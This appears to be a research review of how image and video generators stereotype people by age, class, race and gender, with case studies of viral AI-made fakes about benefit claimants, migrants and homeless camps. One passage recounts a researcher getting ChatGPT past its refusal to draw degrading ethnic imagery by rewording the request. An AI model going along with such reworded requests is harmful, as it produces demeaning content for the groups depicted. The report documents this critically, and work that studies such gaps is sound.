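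ChatGPT's descriptions of people in generated images can also disagree with the images. For the prompt about Alexa reading the newspaper, one image showed a man in his thirties or forties, but ChatGPT described him as 58 when De Ninno and colleagues asked about him. It also described a man doing yoga as a woman. ChatGPT may have asked the image model for a man of 58 and been given a younger one, but its description can't confirm this because it came after the image was made. Chatbots' explanations of their pictures are also poor evidence. When Kwon and colleagues asked for such explanations, some chatbots answered that they couldn't know because a separate model had made the pictures.

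### Poverty in faces, houses and dirt

There is less evidence on poverty than on age, and it is older. For *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2022), Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for 100 photos of "the face of a poor person". The faces had dark skin and features stereotypically associated with Black people. When the researchers asked for "a white poor person", most faces still had darker skin, and some had blue eyes.

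The paper itself criticises the request, since a person's income can't be seen in their face. The request was still a useful test because it showed that the model used skin colour as a sign of poverty.

The model applied the same association to buildings. The prompts "an African man and his fancy house" and "an African man and his mansion" both produced a simple hut or a broken structure. "A wealthy African man and his house" put the man in a suit but did not change the house. In OpenAI's DALL-E, an African man stood next to a plainer, more worn-down house than an American man did. When both men were in the same picture, the house was in good condition.

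These pictures show that a word about a person can change the condition of the building behind him, even when the prompt describes the building differently. Bianchi and colleagues chose striking examples, so the pictures can't show how often this happened. The effect matters for images of social housing because, if "tenant" works in the same way, a prompt for "a tenant in her newly renovated flat" might still produce damp walls.

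Job titles also indicate class, and they are easier to compare between image and video models. Chefs in the US earn nearly twice as much as cooks, and a larger share of cooks than of chefs are white. Yet Stable Diffusion showed most cooks as non-white and most chefs as white. Kapwing's 2025 test of four video models also found more white people in high-paid jobs than in low-paid ones. This is some evidence that video models link race to pay too, though Kapwing's method has weaknesses. Nobody appears to have repeated the test with huts and mansions on video models.

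By contrast, most of the figures in Kwon and colleagues' 208 images from 2025 for negative words such as "cruel" and "selfish" were white men, and the researchers identified only 14 people of colour. They suggest that white men may dominate the training data or that developers may have trained the models to avoid negative portrayals of minorities, but they tested neither explanation. If the second is right, a current model might draw "a poor person" as white, and the 2022 result would be out of date.

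The same study recorded cleanliness and clothing as hints of social class. Adding "ugliness" to a prompt made the people look dirtier, while nobody generated with the positive words looked unclean. Clothing hardly changed. This shows that the models associate dirt with ugliness, but it reveals little about poverty because the researchers never prompted for a poor person.

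## Experiments on how stereotypes enter a video model

A stereotype can enter a text-to-video system through its training clips and captions, its text encoder, preference tuning or prompt rewriting. The experimental evidence is strongest for preference tuning, because researchers have changed the preferences, kept the rest of the system the same and counted who appeared in the videos. Experiments on the text encoder have found a gender bias in the encoder and a similar bias in the generated clips, but they don't show whether one causes the other. Claims about captions and prompt rewriting are mostly inferences. All these experiments cover gender and ethnicity, so any conclusions drawn from them about age or class are also inferences.

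### How VideoBiasEval counts people

*From Preferences to Prejudice* uses its VideoBiasEval framework to track gender and ethnicity through several stages of training. The framework covers 42 activities, such as baking, driving, praying, crying and sweeping, each in a fixed setting. In 42 prompts the actor is just "a person", and in another 294 the actor belongs to one of seven named ethnic groups. Each model tested generated ten clips per prompt, for a total of 3,360.

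Three vision-language models labelled the main figure's gender and ethnicity in 16 frames of each clip. A majority vote across the frames, and then across the three models, gave each clip its final labels. Three people checked 400 clips, and the automatic labels correlated with theirs at 0.89 for gender and 0.73 for ethnicity.

The gender score is

score = (men − women) / (men + women)

which is 1 if everyone is a man, 0 for an even split and −1 if everyone is a woman. The researchers calculate it from the prompts that name an ethnicity. An even split is a fairer target here than in audits of job titles. Women eat, sleep and walk about as much as men do, so for many of these activities equal shares and real-world shares nearly coincide.

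The paper defines a group's ethnicity score as its share of the clips minus one seventh, so the lowest possible score should be −0.143, but some published scores are as low as −0.43. The scores convert into whole numbers of clips that add up to 420 only if the researchers subtracted one divided by the number of groups that appeared, instead of one seventh. The ethnicity counts for video models below use that conversion.

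### Training clips and captions

Captions can teach a model a default through what they leave out. Suppose 20 of every 100 training clips of tenants show an older person. The captions mention age in 16 of those 20 clips ("an elderly tenant") and never mention it in the other 80. The plain word "tenant" then accompanies 80 younger people and only four older ones. A model that copied those proportions would show an older tenant less than 5% of the time, although older people make up 20% of the footage. In general, the default share of older people would be

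share = p(1 − m) / [ p(1 − m) + (1 − p)(1 − n) ]

where p is their share of the footage, m is how often captions mention age when the person is old, and n is how often they mention it when the person is younger. If m and n are equal, the result is simply p. The distortion comes from the difference between the two rates.

The 16 captions that do mention age could also teach the model to associate "elderly" with scenes such as care homes, if people use the word mainly when age is the point of the scene. The same could happen with class. Few captions describe a kitchen as "middle-class", but footage labelled "social housing" may come largely from news reports about disrepair.

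This account is a hypothesis with invented numbers. The VideoBiasEval team measured something close to it for gender and ethnicity in WebVid-10M, a collection of captioned clips used to train two open video models, ModelScope and VideoCrafter-2:

| | WebVid-10M | ModelScope | VideoCrafter-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 44.5% | 74% | 88% |
| White people | 39% | 97% | 89% |

The training clips lean slightly towards women, so their gender imbalance can't explain why the models default to men. The team suggests that this default came from the image model each video model is built on, but did not test this. For ethnicity, the models lean the same way as the data, but much further.

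Even that comparison is uncertain, because the team found a gender for 469,153 clips but an ethnicity for only 67,081. Face-labelling software would normally record both, so the labels probably come from the captions. If so, the captions may often have left out ethnicity when the person was white, and the real white share could be well above 39%.

Captions could also explain the odd result for gender. If captions use "woman" for women but "worker" or "chef" for men, a count of gender words will overstate the share of women in the footage, and the model will learn that a person with no stated gender is usually a man. To test this, researchers would have to train the same model twice on the same clips with different captions, which the WebVid comparison doesn't do.

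Developers can control captions more easily than footage. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026), the company annotated its training video with captions at different levels of detail. The card lists "diverse synthetic captioning" as a safety measure to help the model represent a wide variety of concepts accurately, but gives no figures on bias. Synthetic captions would help reduce age stereotypes if they mentioned age as often for young people as for old people, but captioning software trained on human captions might mention age only when the person is old.

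### A lean in the text encoder

Zhong, Song and colleagues (2026), in *FAIRT2V*, looked for gender in a prompt before the video model had produced a single frame. They took 16 occupations and wrote three versions of each prompt, such as "a doctor is writing a report", "a male doctor is writing a report" and "a female doctor is writing a report". They used CLIP as the text encoder to turn each version into a vector. If the encoder treated "doctor" as neutral, the first vector would be equally similar to the other two. The bias index measures how far it departs from that:

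bias index = similarity(neutral, male) − similarity(neutral, female)

In an invented example, the neutral doctor prompt has a similarity of 0.95 to the male version and 0.91 to the female version. The index is 0.04, so the prompt leans male. A nurse prompt with similarities of 0.90 and 0.96 has an index of −0.06 and leans female. Both prompts lean this way before the video model processes them.

To put all the jobs on one scale, Zhong and colleagues build a single gender axis. For each job *i*, they take the direction from the female vector to the male vector and reverse it if the job leans female. They then weight this direction, l_i, by the size of the job's bias index relative to the largest one. In the example, the nurse has a weight of 1 and the doctor has a weight of 0.67. The axis g is the weighted sum, scaled to a length of 1, and the gender-leaning score s is the neutral vector's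 projection onto it:

g = Σ w_i · l_i / ‖Σ w_i · l_i‖

s_i = neutral_i · g

The sign of s gives the direction of the lean, and the magnitude of s gives its strength. Taken literally, the reversal makes female-leaning jobs partly cancel out male-leaning ones in the sum, so each score depends on which other jobs are on the list. The simple bias index doesn't have this problem.

Zhong and colleagues then used neutral prompts to make 100 clips for each of four jobs with Open-Sora, an open text-to-video model. The scores leaned male for CEOs and doctors and female for nurses and teachers, and most people in the clips matched the gender the scores favored. In another set of 60 clips per job, the human labels work out to 100% men for CEOs, about 96% men for doctors, 99% women for nurses and 63% women for teachers. Four jobs are a small sample, and the researchers chose them for their known gender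 imbalance.

They argue that the video model then reinforces the lean. At each step of removing noise, Open-Sora makes one estimate with the prompt (e_p) and one without it (e_0), and exaggerates the difference:

estimate = e_0 + α(e_p − e_0)

With α set to 7.5, any gender implied by the prompt's vector affects the picture at each of the 50 steps used to make a clip. This mechanism is plausible, but the experiments kept α fixed, so they don't show how much it contributes.

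The best evidence comes from changing the prompt's vector without changing the video model, which took the CEO clips from all men to a split no more uneven than about 79 to 21. The vector therefore strongly influences gender. But this doesn't prove Zhong and colleagues' conclusion that the bias started in the encoder, because typing "a female CEO" would also produce women, whatever had caused the male default.

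The finding may not apply to other encoders either. When Zhong and colleagues adjusted the output of Open-Sora's second encoder, T5, instead of CLIP's, the imbalance for CEOs and doctors averaged 0.122 on their scale, compared with 0.121 in the unaltered model. They interpret the T5 result as over-correction, but the scale doesn't show which gender is in the majority, so the figure could reflect either a reversal or no change. Newer systems may not have a separate encoder to examine. Google DeepMind, for example, describes Gemini Omni Flash as a transformer with built-in support for text, images, audio and video.

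### From people's choices to reward models

Preference tuning starts with people choosing between images. VideoBiasEval analysed two collections of such choices, HPDv2 and Pick-a-Pic, in which people saw a caption with two images and picked the better match. Keeping only images of the 42 activities left 28,783 usable comparisons from HPDv2 and 14,958 from Pick-a-Pic.

To test for gender preferences, the team looked at cases where people chose between a picture of a man and a picture of a woman. In HPDv2, people chose the man more often for 18 of the 26 activities with enough data. In Pick-a-Pic, they chose the woman more often for 11 of 18. If each activity were a coin toss, a split at least that uneven would occur about 8% of the time for HPDv2 and 48% of the time for Pick-a-Pic. This is weak evidence of a preference for men in HPDv2 and almost no evidence of a preference in Pick-a-Pic.

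White people made up 43% of the people in HPDv2 and 40% in Pick-a-Pic. *From Preferences to Prejudice* treats this as a preference for white people, but the image models that supplied the pictures may simply have produced many white people. Showing a preference would require comparing the chosen pictures with the rejected ones, as the team did for gender.

A reward model learns from choices like these to predict which pictures people will like. The team tested HPSv2.0, trained on HPDv2; PickScore, trained on Pick-a-Pic; and HPSv2.1, trained on a newer dataset that its developers haven't released. All three started as CLIP, so CLIP's scores serve as the baseline.

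For this test, the team used the image model FLUX to make 100 pictures for each combination of activity, ethnicity and gender. Each reward model then scored the pictures against a prompt that didn't mention gender, such as "An East Asian person is baking a batch of cookies". The difference between the average scores for men and women, measured in standard deviations, shows which gender the reward model favours.

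CLIP slightly favoured women (−0.07). HPSv2.0 strongly favoured men (+0.60), while HPSv2.1 (−0.10) and PickScore (−0.12) were not statistically different from CLIP. HPDv2 is also the collection with some sign of a preference for men, so its preference probably passed into HPSv2.0 and grew, though this link rests on one dataset and one reward model. With ethnicity, by contrast, HPSv2.0 favoured white people slightly less than CLIP did, even though they were the largest group in its training data.

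CLIP's near-neutral score is also some evidence against the theory that the text encoder causes the male default. CLIP matched these ungendered prompts to pictures of men and women about equally well, yet VideoCrafter-2 showed men 88% of the time for the same activities. The bias Zhong and colleagues found in CLIP may be specific to jobs, or the male default for everyday activities may come from another part of the system.

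### What tuning did to the video model

The team then tuned a faster version of the video model VideoCrafter-2 separately with each of the three reward models. During tuning, the reward model scores the frames and the software adjusts the video model to raise the score. The starting model and training method stayed the same, so differences between the three results must come from the reward model or from chance.

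| Version | Reward model's gender score | Men | White people, out of 420 clips | Ethnic groups that appeared, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | – | 90% | 374 | 4 |
| Tuned with HPSv2.0 | +0.60 | 96% | 364 | 2 |
| Tuned with HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | 61% | 390 | 2 |
| Tuned with PickScore | −0.12 | 69% | 371 | 5 |

All three changes in the share of men are far too large to be chance. The team also built one reward model to favour men and another to favour women. Using the first produced 98% men, and using the second produced 65%. This is the clearest causal evidence at any stage that changing the preferences changes who appears in the video.

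The size of the change is harder to predict. The strong preference in HPSv2.0 slightly more than doubled the odds of a man, from about 9 to 1 to about 22 to 1. The preference in HPSv2.1 was only a sixth as strong, but it cut the original odds nearly sixfold, to about 1.6 to 1. Perhaps HPSv2.1 rewards something that happens to appear with women in this model's clips, such as soft light or close-ups. The study did not include a version tuned with plain CLIP, which would have shown how much of the change came from human preferences.

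Other training choices matter too. T2V-Turbo, an existing model tuned from VideoCrafter-2, used HPSv2.1 together with two models that score whole videos. The share of men in its videos rose from 88% to 92%, whereas HPSv2.1 accompanied a fall in the other case. The increase was largest for prompts that named a Black person, from 81% to 90%. Those prompts also showed the largest increase in InstructVideo, a tuned version of ModelScope. An average across all groups would hide this drop in the share of women among the Black people shown.

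Tuning with HPSv2.0 or HPSv2.1 did not greatly reduce the overrepresentation of white people, who appeared in 87% to 93% of clips in every version of the model. The published ethnicity scores suggest a large reduction, but they fell mainly because fewer groups shared the baseline. Black and East Asian people together appeared in 12 clips before tuning and in none after tuning with HPSv2.0 or HPSv2.1.

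Tuning also made the figure's identity steadier. The team measured this as the share of a clip's 16 frames whose label matches the label for the whole clip. Before tuning, the average was 89% for ethnicity, so about two frames in each clip disagreed with the rest. With HPSv2.1 it rose to 96%. The share of clips with the same label in every frame shows the change more clearly:

| Version | Same gender in all frames | Same ethnicity in all frames |
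|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 88.5% | 56.7% |
| Tuned with HPSv2.0 | 98.3% | 70.5% |
| Tuned with HPSv2.1 | 94.4% | 83.3% |
| Tuned with PickScore | 94.1% | 75.6% |

Viewers presumably want a person's face to stay the same throughout a clip. The team worries that stable, polished clips also make a stereotyped figure look natural, whereas flickering would have made it look like an error. But identity became steadier with all three reward models, including the two that greatly reduced the share of men, so steadiness isn't in itself a sign of stereotyping. Some of the added steadiness may also come from the labelling, because software can label sharp frames more consistently than blurred ones.

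### Whether a taste for attractive pictures removes old faces and poor homes

If people tend to choose pictures with smooth skin and bright, tidy rooms, preference tuning could make old faces and poor homes rarer. This is a hypothesis, since VideoBiasEval doesn't measure age, class or attractiveness.

A standard mathematical model of preference tuning shows how it could happen. In that model, the tuned system's probability of producing a clip x is

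new(x) ∝ old(x) · exp( r(x) / β )

where r is the reward model's score and β sets how closely the tuned system must stay to the original. Suppose clips of older people score lower than other clips by an amount d. The odds of seeing an older person then shrink by a factor of exp(d/β). If older people appeared in 10% of clips before tuning and d equals β, they would appear in about 4% afterwards. Nobody would have to dislike old people for this to happen, as long as the small difference in scores was consistent. The gender results are a reason not to trust the formula for exact predictions, because there the size of the effect didn't follow the size of the preference.

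WIRED's observation that the people in Sora's clips were overwhelmingly young, slim and attractive fits the hypothesis, but training footage full of young, attractive people would produce the same result. Tuning could also make old age and poverty look more dramatic instead of making them rarer. Many people like portraits of weathered faces and photographs of crumbling buildings, and a reward model that learned this taste might give a high score to a deeply lined fisherman or a picturesque slum.

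The effect should also depend on the prompt. The reward models score both how good a picture looks and how well it fits the prompt, so an old face should lower the score less when the user asks for an old person. If the hypothesis is right, tuning would distort depictions more when the prompt doesn't mention age than when it asks for an old person. VideoBiasEval's method could test this with little change, by scoring pictures of people aged 30 and 75 against prompts that don't mention age.

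Tuning would probably make the model show homes as tidy flats in warm light, even when the prompt mentions social housing. That would weaken the stereotype of the squalid estate, but a tenant might struggle to generate a video that shows damp. Filtering could have a similar effect before tuning begins. Google DeepMind filtered the training videos for Gemini Omni Flash by quality, among other things, but the model card doesn't define quality. If the filter removed dark or shaky footage, it would remove many videos that residents had filmed on their phones and keep more of the professional news footage.

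### Prompt rewriting

According to Google Cloud's *Turn off Veo on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's prompt rewriter*, Gemini rewrites prompts for Veo 2 by default, adding video description, camera motions, transcription and sound effects. Developers can switch the rewriter off, but Google warns that the clips may then look worse and match the prompt less closely. Developers can read the rewritten text only if the original prompt has fewer than 30 words, so an auditor could use a short prompt such as "A tenant talks about her flat" to see exactly what Gemini added.

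The instructions for switching the rewriter off list only Veo 2, so it is unclear from them whether Google rewrites prompts for Veo 3.1. For still images, Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* lists the rewriter as on by default for several versions of Imagen 3 and Imagen 4. Google's developer guide to Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash, which belongs to a newer line of models, shows a step labelled "thought" between the user's prompt and the finished video. If the model plans the scene in words during that step, it may be doing the rewriter's job itself, which would make it harder for an auditor to separate the added words from the video generation.

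For Sora 2, the evidence is indirect: it comes from the difference between the app's and the API's clips about depression.

If a rewriter defaults to young people, as the language models that Sojib and colleagues tested did, the video model will probably show young people. When Zhong and colleagues specified a man or a woman, Open-Sora consistently showed a person of that gender, whatever the job. Neither finding shows how often a rewriter adds an age. Google doesn't specifically list people's ages among the additions, though "video description" could easily include them.

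A rewriter could also reduce the variety that random noise produces. Suppose a video model shows an older tenant in 10 of every 100 clips generated from the user's original prompt. If the rewriter adds "in her thirties" to 80 of the 100 prompts and leaves age out of the other 20, only about two clips will show an older tenant.

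## Fake videos of benefit claimants and poor neighbourhoods

Training and prompt rewriting can introduce stereotypes that the user didn't ask for, but people also use video generators to make stereotypes on purpose. Clips of invented benefit claimants, migrants and homeless people have drawn millions of views. Most of the evidence comes from journalists and fact-checkers, who usually see the finished clip but not the prompt, so it is hard to tell how much of a portrayal the user requested and how much the model added.

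### The food-stamp clips of autumn 2025

About 42 million Americans get help buying food through the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which many still call food stamps. When a government shutdown threatened the payments due in November 2025, fake videos of recipients spread quickly. Duke (2025), in *Video of Atlanta Lady Saying She Sells Her $2,000 In SNAP*, traced one of them to a TikTok post of 28 October. In the 15-second clip, a woman on an Atlanta pavement tells a reporter that she gets over $2,500 a month in stamps and sells $2,000 worth for $1,200 to $1,500 in cash. The reporter's microphone has the logo of Fox 5 Atlanta, a real station, but a veteran of its newsroom did not recognise the reporter.

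The sums are implausible. The maximum benefit for a family of seven was $1,571 a month in October 2025, according to The Root. Wilkins, in *Fox News Falls for AI-Generated Footage of Poor People Raging*, puts the average at $177 per person. At that rate, $2,500 is roughly the total for 14 people.

The TikTok account labelled the clip as AI-generated, and its profile makes clear that its videos aren't real. Other people then copied the clip to other platforms without the label. Much of the deception probably began with these copies, whatever the maker intended.

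AfroTech, citing the technology site Futurism, says a clip of a woman selling $2,500 a month in food stamps was made with Sora 2. HuffPost's *This Racist SNAP Video Is Everywhere Online* also attributes many of the SNAP clips to Sora, but at least one predates Sora 2, which OpenAI released in September 2025. Black Enterprise's *Internet Enraged Over Racist AI Videos Depicting Black Women Yelling* dates that clip, set in a government office, to July 2025. It went viral again during the shutdown.

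The health policy organisation KFF monitored social media during the shutdown. KFF's *Fake AI-Generated Videos Perpetuate Stereotypes About SNAP Recipients* reports that the clips mostly showed Black women arguing with shop staff, stealing groceries or boasting about living on benefits without a job. Several reached millions of views within days. The clips repeat the "welfare queen" stereotype of a Black woman getting rich on public money, which dates from the 1970s and 1980s. Tom Mould, a folklore professor whom HuffPost interviewed, thinks many of them are set in grocery stores because that is where Americans see strangers pay with benefit cards and suspect fraud.

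Real recipients differ from those in the videos. In the Pew Research Center figures that HuffPost quotes, 44.6% of adult recipients in 2020 were white, 27% were Black and 21.9% were Latino. White people were the largest group, although HuffPost calls them the majority. WSB-TV's *‘Digital blackface’* attributes a white share of 62% to Pew, perhaps because that figure includes Latino people who identify as white. Both reports give the Black share as 27%, so Black women make up at most 27% of adult recipients. More than half of SNAP households with children have earnings from work, according to KFF.

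Investigators had found someone guilty of fraud in about 14 of every 10,000 SNAP households, according to a 2018 Congressional Research Service report cited by HuffPost. That figure counts only proven cases. KFF adds that more than 98% of recipients were eligible, but an eligible person can still sell her benefits. Neither figure measures how many people do what the woman in Atlanta describes, though neither is evidence that it is common.

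On 31 October, Fox News Digital ran a story headlined "SNAP Beneficiaries Threaten to Ransack Stores Over Government Shutdown". TheWrap's *Fox News Digital Falls for AI Videos of Fake SNAP Beneficiaries’ Complaints* reports that the story quoted several TikTok videos as real, including one in which a woman with seven children complains about their seven fathers. Fox then rewrote the story under the headline "AI Videos of SNAP Beneficiaries Complaining About Cuts Go Viral". An editor's note acknowledged that the original story had not said the videos appeared to be AI-generated.

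After first treating fake women as real, Fox may have made the opposite mistake in its rewrite. One of the women it quoted had said taxpayers were responsible for taking care of her children, and the new version described her video as apparently AI-generated. According to HuffPost, she is a real person who was joking, and someone had cut the context out of her video. If so, ordinary editing had produced the same stereotype as the video generators. Futurism also had to correct several references to clips in Wilkins's article.

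Another clip supposedly showed a Walmart in Louisiana during a fault in the benefit-card system. Schenk (2025), in *Fake Walmart SNAP EBT Glitch Video Does NOT Show Events In Louisiana*, found signs of AI generation, such as a ceiling that changes as the camera turns. Grok, the chatbot on X, had wrongly attributed the footage to two Louisiana towns in 2013.

The clips varied in their politics. Thompson (2025), in *FAKE Video Of Trump Supporters Without Their Red MAGA Hats In Line*, examined a TikTok clip from 3 November that had a Sora watermark and that its maker had labelled as AI-generated. It shows Trump supporters queuing at a food bank without their red hats. The joke is about hypocrisy rather than fraud, but it also relies on the idea that needing free food is shameful.

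### Free houses and an invented university in Britain

The documented British clips are mostly about migrants, and when they mention housing, they usually show it as something migrants get for free. *FAKE Video Of Migrant Saying 'I Want My Money And Free House'* (Thompson, 2026) checks an eight-second clip that an X account posted on 31 May 2026. The clip shows a crowd who have supposedly just crossed the Channel and a man demanding money and a house. Its maker used an image-to-video model to animate a New York Times photograph, published in April 2015, of migrants in Libya awaiting return to their home countries. Real people photographed in Libya therefore appear to be in Britain, making a demand they never made.

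Another TikTok account relied even less on AI generation. London Centric's *Hate brings views* concerns a TikToker who secretly filmed inside real London homes. According to the Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), which researches online disinformation, the footage was turned into AI-narrated tours that falsely claimed illegal immigrants had been given homes in Knightsbridge and Chelsea for free. Someone claiming to be the TikToker told London Centric that the motive was views.

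The most watched British clip among these cases shows a lecture hall at "Croydon University", full of mostly young Black men in hoods. Croydon, a borough in south London, has no such university. Times Higher Education's *Viral disinformation about London safety ‘damaging universities’* (2026) reports that the clip had over 12 million views on TikTok alone, and that a "graduation" sequel had 1.7 million. The joke depends on viewers finding these students out of place in a lecture hall, which is a prejudice about class and education as well as race.

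CIR collected more than 150 posts and videos about London's supposed decline from five platforms over four days. The AI-generated ones included an arcade game with a British passport as the prize, and mock street interviews in which migrants step off a boat and say they have come for free food or gym memberships. CIR considers the interview format especially persuasive because it resembles amateur journalism. The Atlanta clip uses almost the same format.

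Some altered images can be compared with the original footage. The YouTuber Kurt Caz published a video about Croydon with a thumbnail showing a cyclist in a balaclava and, behind him, shop signs in Arabic. In the video itself, LBC reports, the cyclist's face is uncovered and the signs are in English. The comparison shows which details somebody thought would make Croydon look threatening, but not whether a person asked for the Arabic signs or an image model added them in response to a vaguer request.

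Fake clips that clearly show British social housing or its tenants are hard to find. The closest case is in Full Fact's *Video of England flags hanging from flats* (30 November 2026), which examines a clip of people hanging flags from their balconies, supposedly after a housing agency told a pensioner to take his down. Full Fact judged the clip AI-generated, partly because the St George's crosses were wrong. The residents are probably meant to be tenants, although housing agencies also manage flats that people own.

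This clip portrays its characters favourably. An official body has wronged an old man, and his neighbours stand up for him. Like the migrant with the free house, the pensioner was invented to argue about who deserves what, but viewers are meant to pity him and resent the migrant. Full Fact's *Cost of living protest video is AI generated* covers another fake about hardship, which combines an interview with an aerial view of a protest that matches no real place in London. Searching only for hostile portrayals would miss both videos.

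### Homeless camps and racist jokes made with Veo

In August 2025 the Trump administration told homeless people to leave Washington, and federal agents were ordered to remove their tents. 404 Media's *Real Footage Combined With AI Slop About DC* describes the TikTok clips that followed. One clip, which has a Veo watermark and resembles a news report, had 146,000 views. Its voiceover describes crews tearing down tents while some residents protest, and calls the camp a community. The script is fairly sympathetic to the residents, but many commenters thanked the president or praised the officers, and some objected to the word "community".

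Two shorter clips, which 404 Media doesn't attribute to a particular tool, had almost a million and almost half a million views. They exaggerate the size and disorder of the camps. In one, tents cover an entire area that looks like the National Mall, the long park in front of the Capitol. An audit that labels the age, gender or ethnicity of a main figure wouldn't detect this distortion, which lies in the number of tents. An auditor would have to count tents or litter and compare the result with photographs of real camps.

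Media Matters' *Racist AI-generated videos are the newest slop garnering millions of views* covers TikTok clips that the American media watchdog linked to Veo 3, which Google released in May 2025. The watchdog based this on Veo labels, hashtags, visible errors and shots of no more than eight seconds, the model's limit at the time. Some of these signs are weak, because other tools also make short clips with errors.

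Most of the clips attack Black people, often showing them as monkeys or criminals. The most popular, with 14.2 million views, shows a police officer opening fire after spotting a Black person. Benefits are a minor theme. In a Spanish-language clip with 25,400 views, a man says that he comes from Venezuela, doesn't want to work and only wants the US government to support him.

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *New AI video tools are fuelling violent racism on TikTok* (2025) reports on British clips with almost 8.5 million views in total. Nearly half of those views went to one clip, in which a white man with a megaphone tells South Asian people on a small boat that they may land only if they promise to wear deodorant. Others show soldiers firing on dinghies. Five of the clips appeared to have a Veo watermark, but in most cases the reporters couldn't tell which tool the makers had used.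 They found no racist clips from Sora, whose app was not yet available in Britain. TikTok removed 23 videos after the reporters contacted the company.

### Money and an older audience

Some people who post these clips may not share the views in them. The Bureau found 11 accounts that posted racist AI-generated videos and had active listings on TikTok Shop, where sellers of other firms' goods usually earn up to 20% of each sale. One account that showed soldiers shooting at a dinghy sold iPhone accessories and walkie-talkies.

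ISD's *Hate for profit* (2025) provides the clearest evidence of a profit motive. ISD, an institute that studies extremism, worked with the Bureau to trace 128 Facebook pages and groups to a network in Sri Lanka. The network had a combined audience of 1.6 million, and over 90% of its pages and groups posted about migration to the UK, mostly in very hostile terms. But some pages occasionally posted in favour of immigration, which a committed campaigner would be unlikely to do. The operator also sold courses on making money from political content.

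In his training videos he claimed that AI-generated clips go viral up to ten times faster than other material. His own network offers little support for this, since its most viewed post, with 8.3 million views, was about a real rally. Such a business may use generators more because they are cheap and fast than because their clips are unusually popular.

Older people feature in this trade mainly as the intended audience. DeSmog's *Sri Lankan ‘Grifters’ Pumping Out AI ‘Energy Policy Rage Bait’* (2026) quotes the operator saying he targets "old people" because "they are the ones who don't like immigrants". He therefore relied partly on a stereotype of older people when choosing whom to reach with stereotypes of migrants. It is not known how many older people watched or believed the posts.

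Other overseas networks also post about housing. The Greater London Authority's *Summary of misinformation and disinformation mapping and risk analysis* (2026) describes at least 42 Facebook pages run from Vietnam, with about 1.25 million followers, that used AI-generated pictures to accuse London's government of failure and housing injustice. CIR notes that the BBC and the Bureau have traced some "decline" accounts to Sri Lanka, Vietnam and Pakistan.

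### What the maker asked for and what the model added

A finished clip and its caption reveal part of what the maker wanted:

| Clip | Almost certainly the maker's choice | The maker's choice or the model's |
|---|---|---|
| Atlanta food-stamp interview | The topic and the city, which are in the caption | The woman's race and clothes, the exact sums |
| "Free house" crowd | The people and their surroundings, which come from a photograph | The man's gestures and tone of voice |
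| "Croydon University" | The name and the lecture hall | The students' race, gender and hoods |
| Washington camp clearance | The event and probably the voiceover | The number and state of the tents |

The food-stamp clips are the hardest to trace to either the prompt or the model. A maker may have typed "a Black woman boasts about selling her food stamps". But Sora 2 makes up dialogue as well as pictures, so a prompt close to the caption, such as "an Atlanta lady tells a reporter why everyone is mad over food stamps", might have produced the same kind of clip. In Kapwing's test of four video models, more than half of the people in low-paid jobs were white, so low income alone seems unlikely to produce an almost entirely Black cast. However, "food stamps" could have a stronger racial association than "cashier" after decades of talk about welfare queens. Explicit requests seem the likelier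 explanation for most of these clips, but nobody has settled the question by requesting "a woman talks about her food stamps" a hundred times and publishing a record of who appears.

The evidence about bleak pictures of future cities is better. In June 2025 the far-right activist Tommy Robinson reposted a clip of "London in 2050", in which Big Ben smoulders above piles of rubbish and crowds in Islamic dress. It drew over half a million views. Malpas reports in *AI tools ‘exploited’ for racist European city videos* that politicians and far-right leaders share such clips with the false suggestion that AI is objectively predicting the future. Reporters at the news agency AFP asked four tools (Veo 3, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT) for images of several cities, including London, as they might look in 2050, and the results were generally positive.

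AFP's check is good evidence that the ruined London wasn't the default depiction and that someone had steered the model towards it. AFP doesn't give the number of attempts, and only one of the four tools is a dedicated video model. The check also provides little evidence about how the tools depict claimants or tenants. Asking for "London in 2050" encourages images of gleaming towers, and a model that shows a bright future for the city may still show its poorest residents as dirty or idle.

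Some makers present their own choices as the model's. Media Matters found a clip with 835,300 views that shows monkeys climbing around an aeroplane, under a caption that begins "i asked ai" and refers to the average experience on Spirit, a budget airline. One viewer commented that even AI was tired of Black people, and more than 2,000 others liked the comment. The caption doesn't mention monkeys, so either the maker left out part of the prompt or the model added them by default. AFP's results make the first explanation far more likely.

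Marc Owen Jones, a disinformation researcher whom Malpas quotes, ran an experiment that shows how a user and a model can produce a stereotype together. ChatGPT refused to show ethnic groups in degrading ways, but agreed to draw "a bleak, diverse, survivalist London" and then to make the picture more inclusive by adding mosques. The final still image shows ragged, bearded men rowing down a Thames full of rubbish, with mosques along the skyline.

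Jones asked ChatGPT for misery and diversity, but he never told it to make the minority residents the miserable ones. Because both words described the whole city, some overlap was almost unavoidable. A fairer test of the model's contribution would ask for "a bleak, survivalist London" without mentioning diversity. If the ragged men still looked Middle Eastern or South Asian, the association would come from the model. Jones's example also shows why a filter that blocks openly degrading requests can miss the same picture when a user describes it in acceptable words.

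Makers also choose which results to post. Suppose that a model gives a neutral prompt a stereotyped result with probability p. The chance of getting at least one such result in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 5%, the chance of getting at least one ugly clip in 20 attempts is 64%. A maker who wants such a clip can therefore probably get one without asking for it, by generating 20 and discarding the rest. Publishing the prompt would not show what the model produces by default unless the maker also published the discarded clips.

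### Why the cases don't add up to a rate

Reporters search for these clips and write about the ones that spread. KFF, Media Matters and the Bureau all looked for offensive material, so their examples can't show what share of generated videos, or even of those about poor people, is hostile.

The Greater London Authority's research comes closest to measuring a trend. Between March 2024 and March 2026, posts on X that portrayed London as in decline rose by 150% to 200%, while all posts about London rose by 7%. Their share of London posts therefore rose to 2.3 to 2.8 times its earlier level. The annex doesn't give the starting share, so it's unclear how common these posts were. The researchers counted posts by keyword, didn't separate AI-generated posts from the rest, and call the results indicative.

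The figures did not cover only falsehoods. spiked's *No, Sadiq, London's decline isn't 'disinformation'* (2026), a hostile comment piece from a British online magazine, objects that City Hall's research includes information that is "based on fact" but used out of context. This objection is fair as far as the numbers go, because a keyword search will pick up an accurate complaint about a stolen phone along with a fake one. The piece also accuses the mayor of wanting to censor opinions, which is a separate argument.

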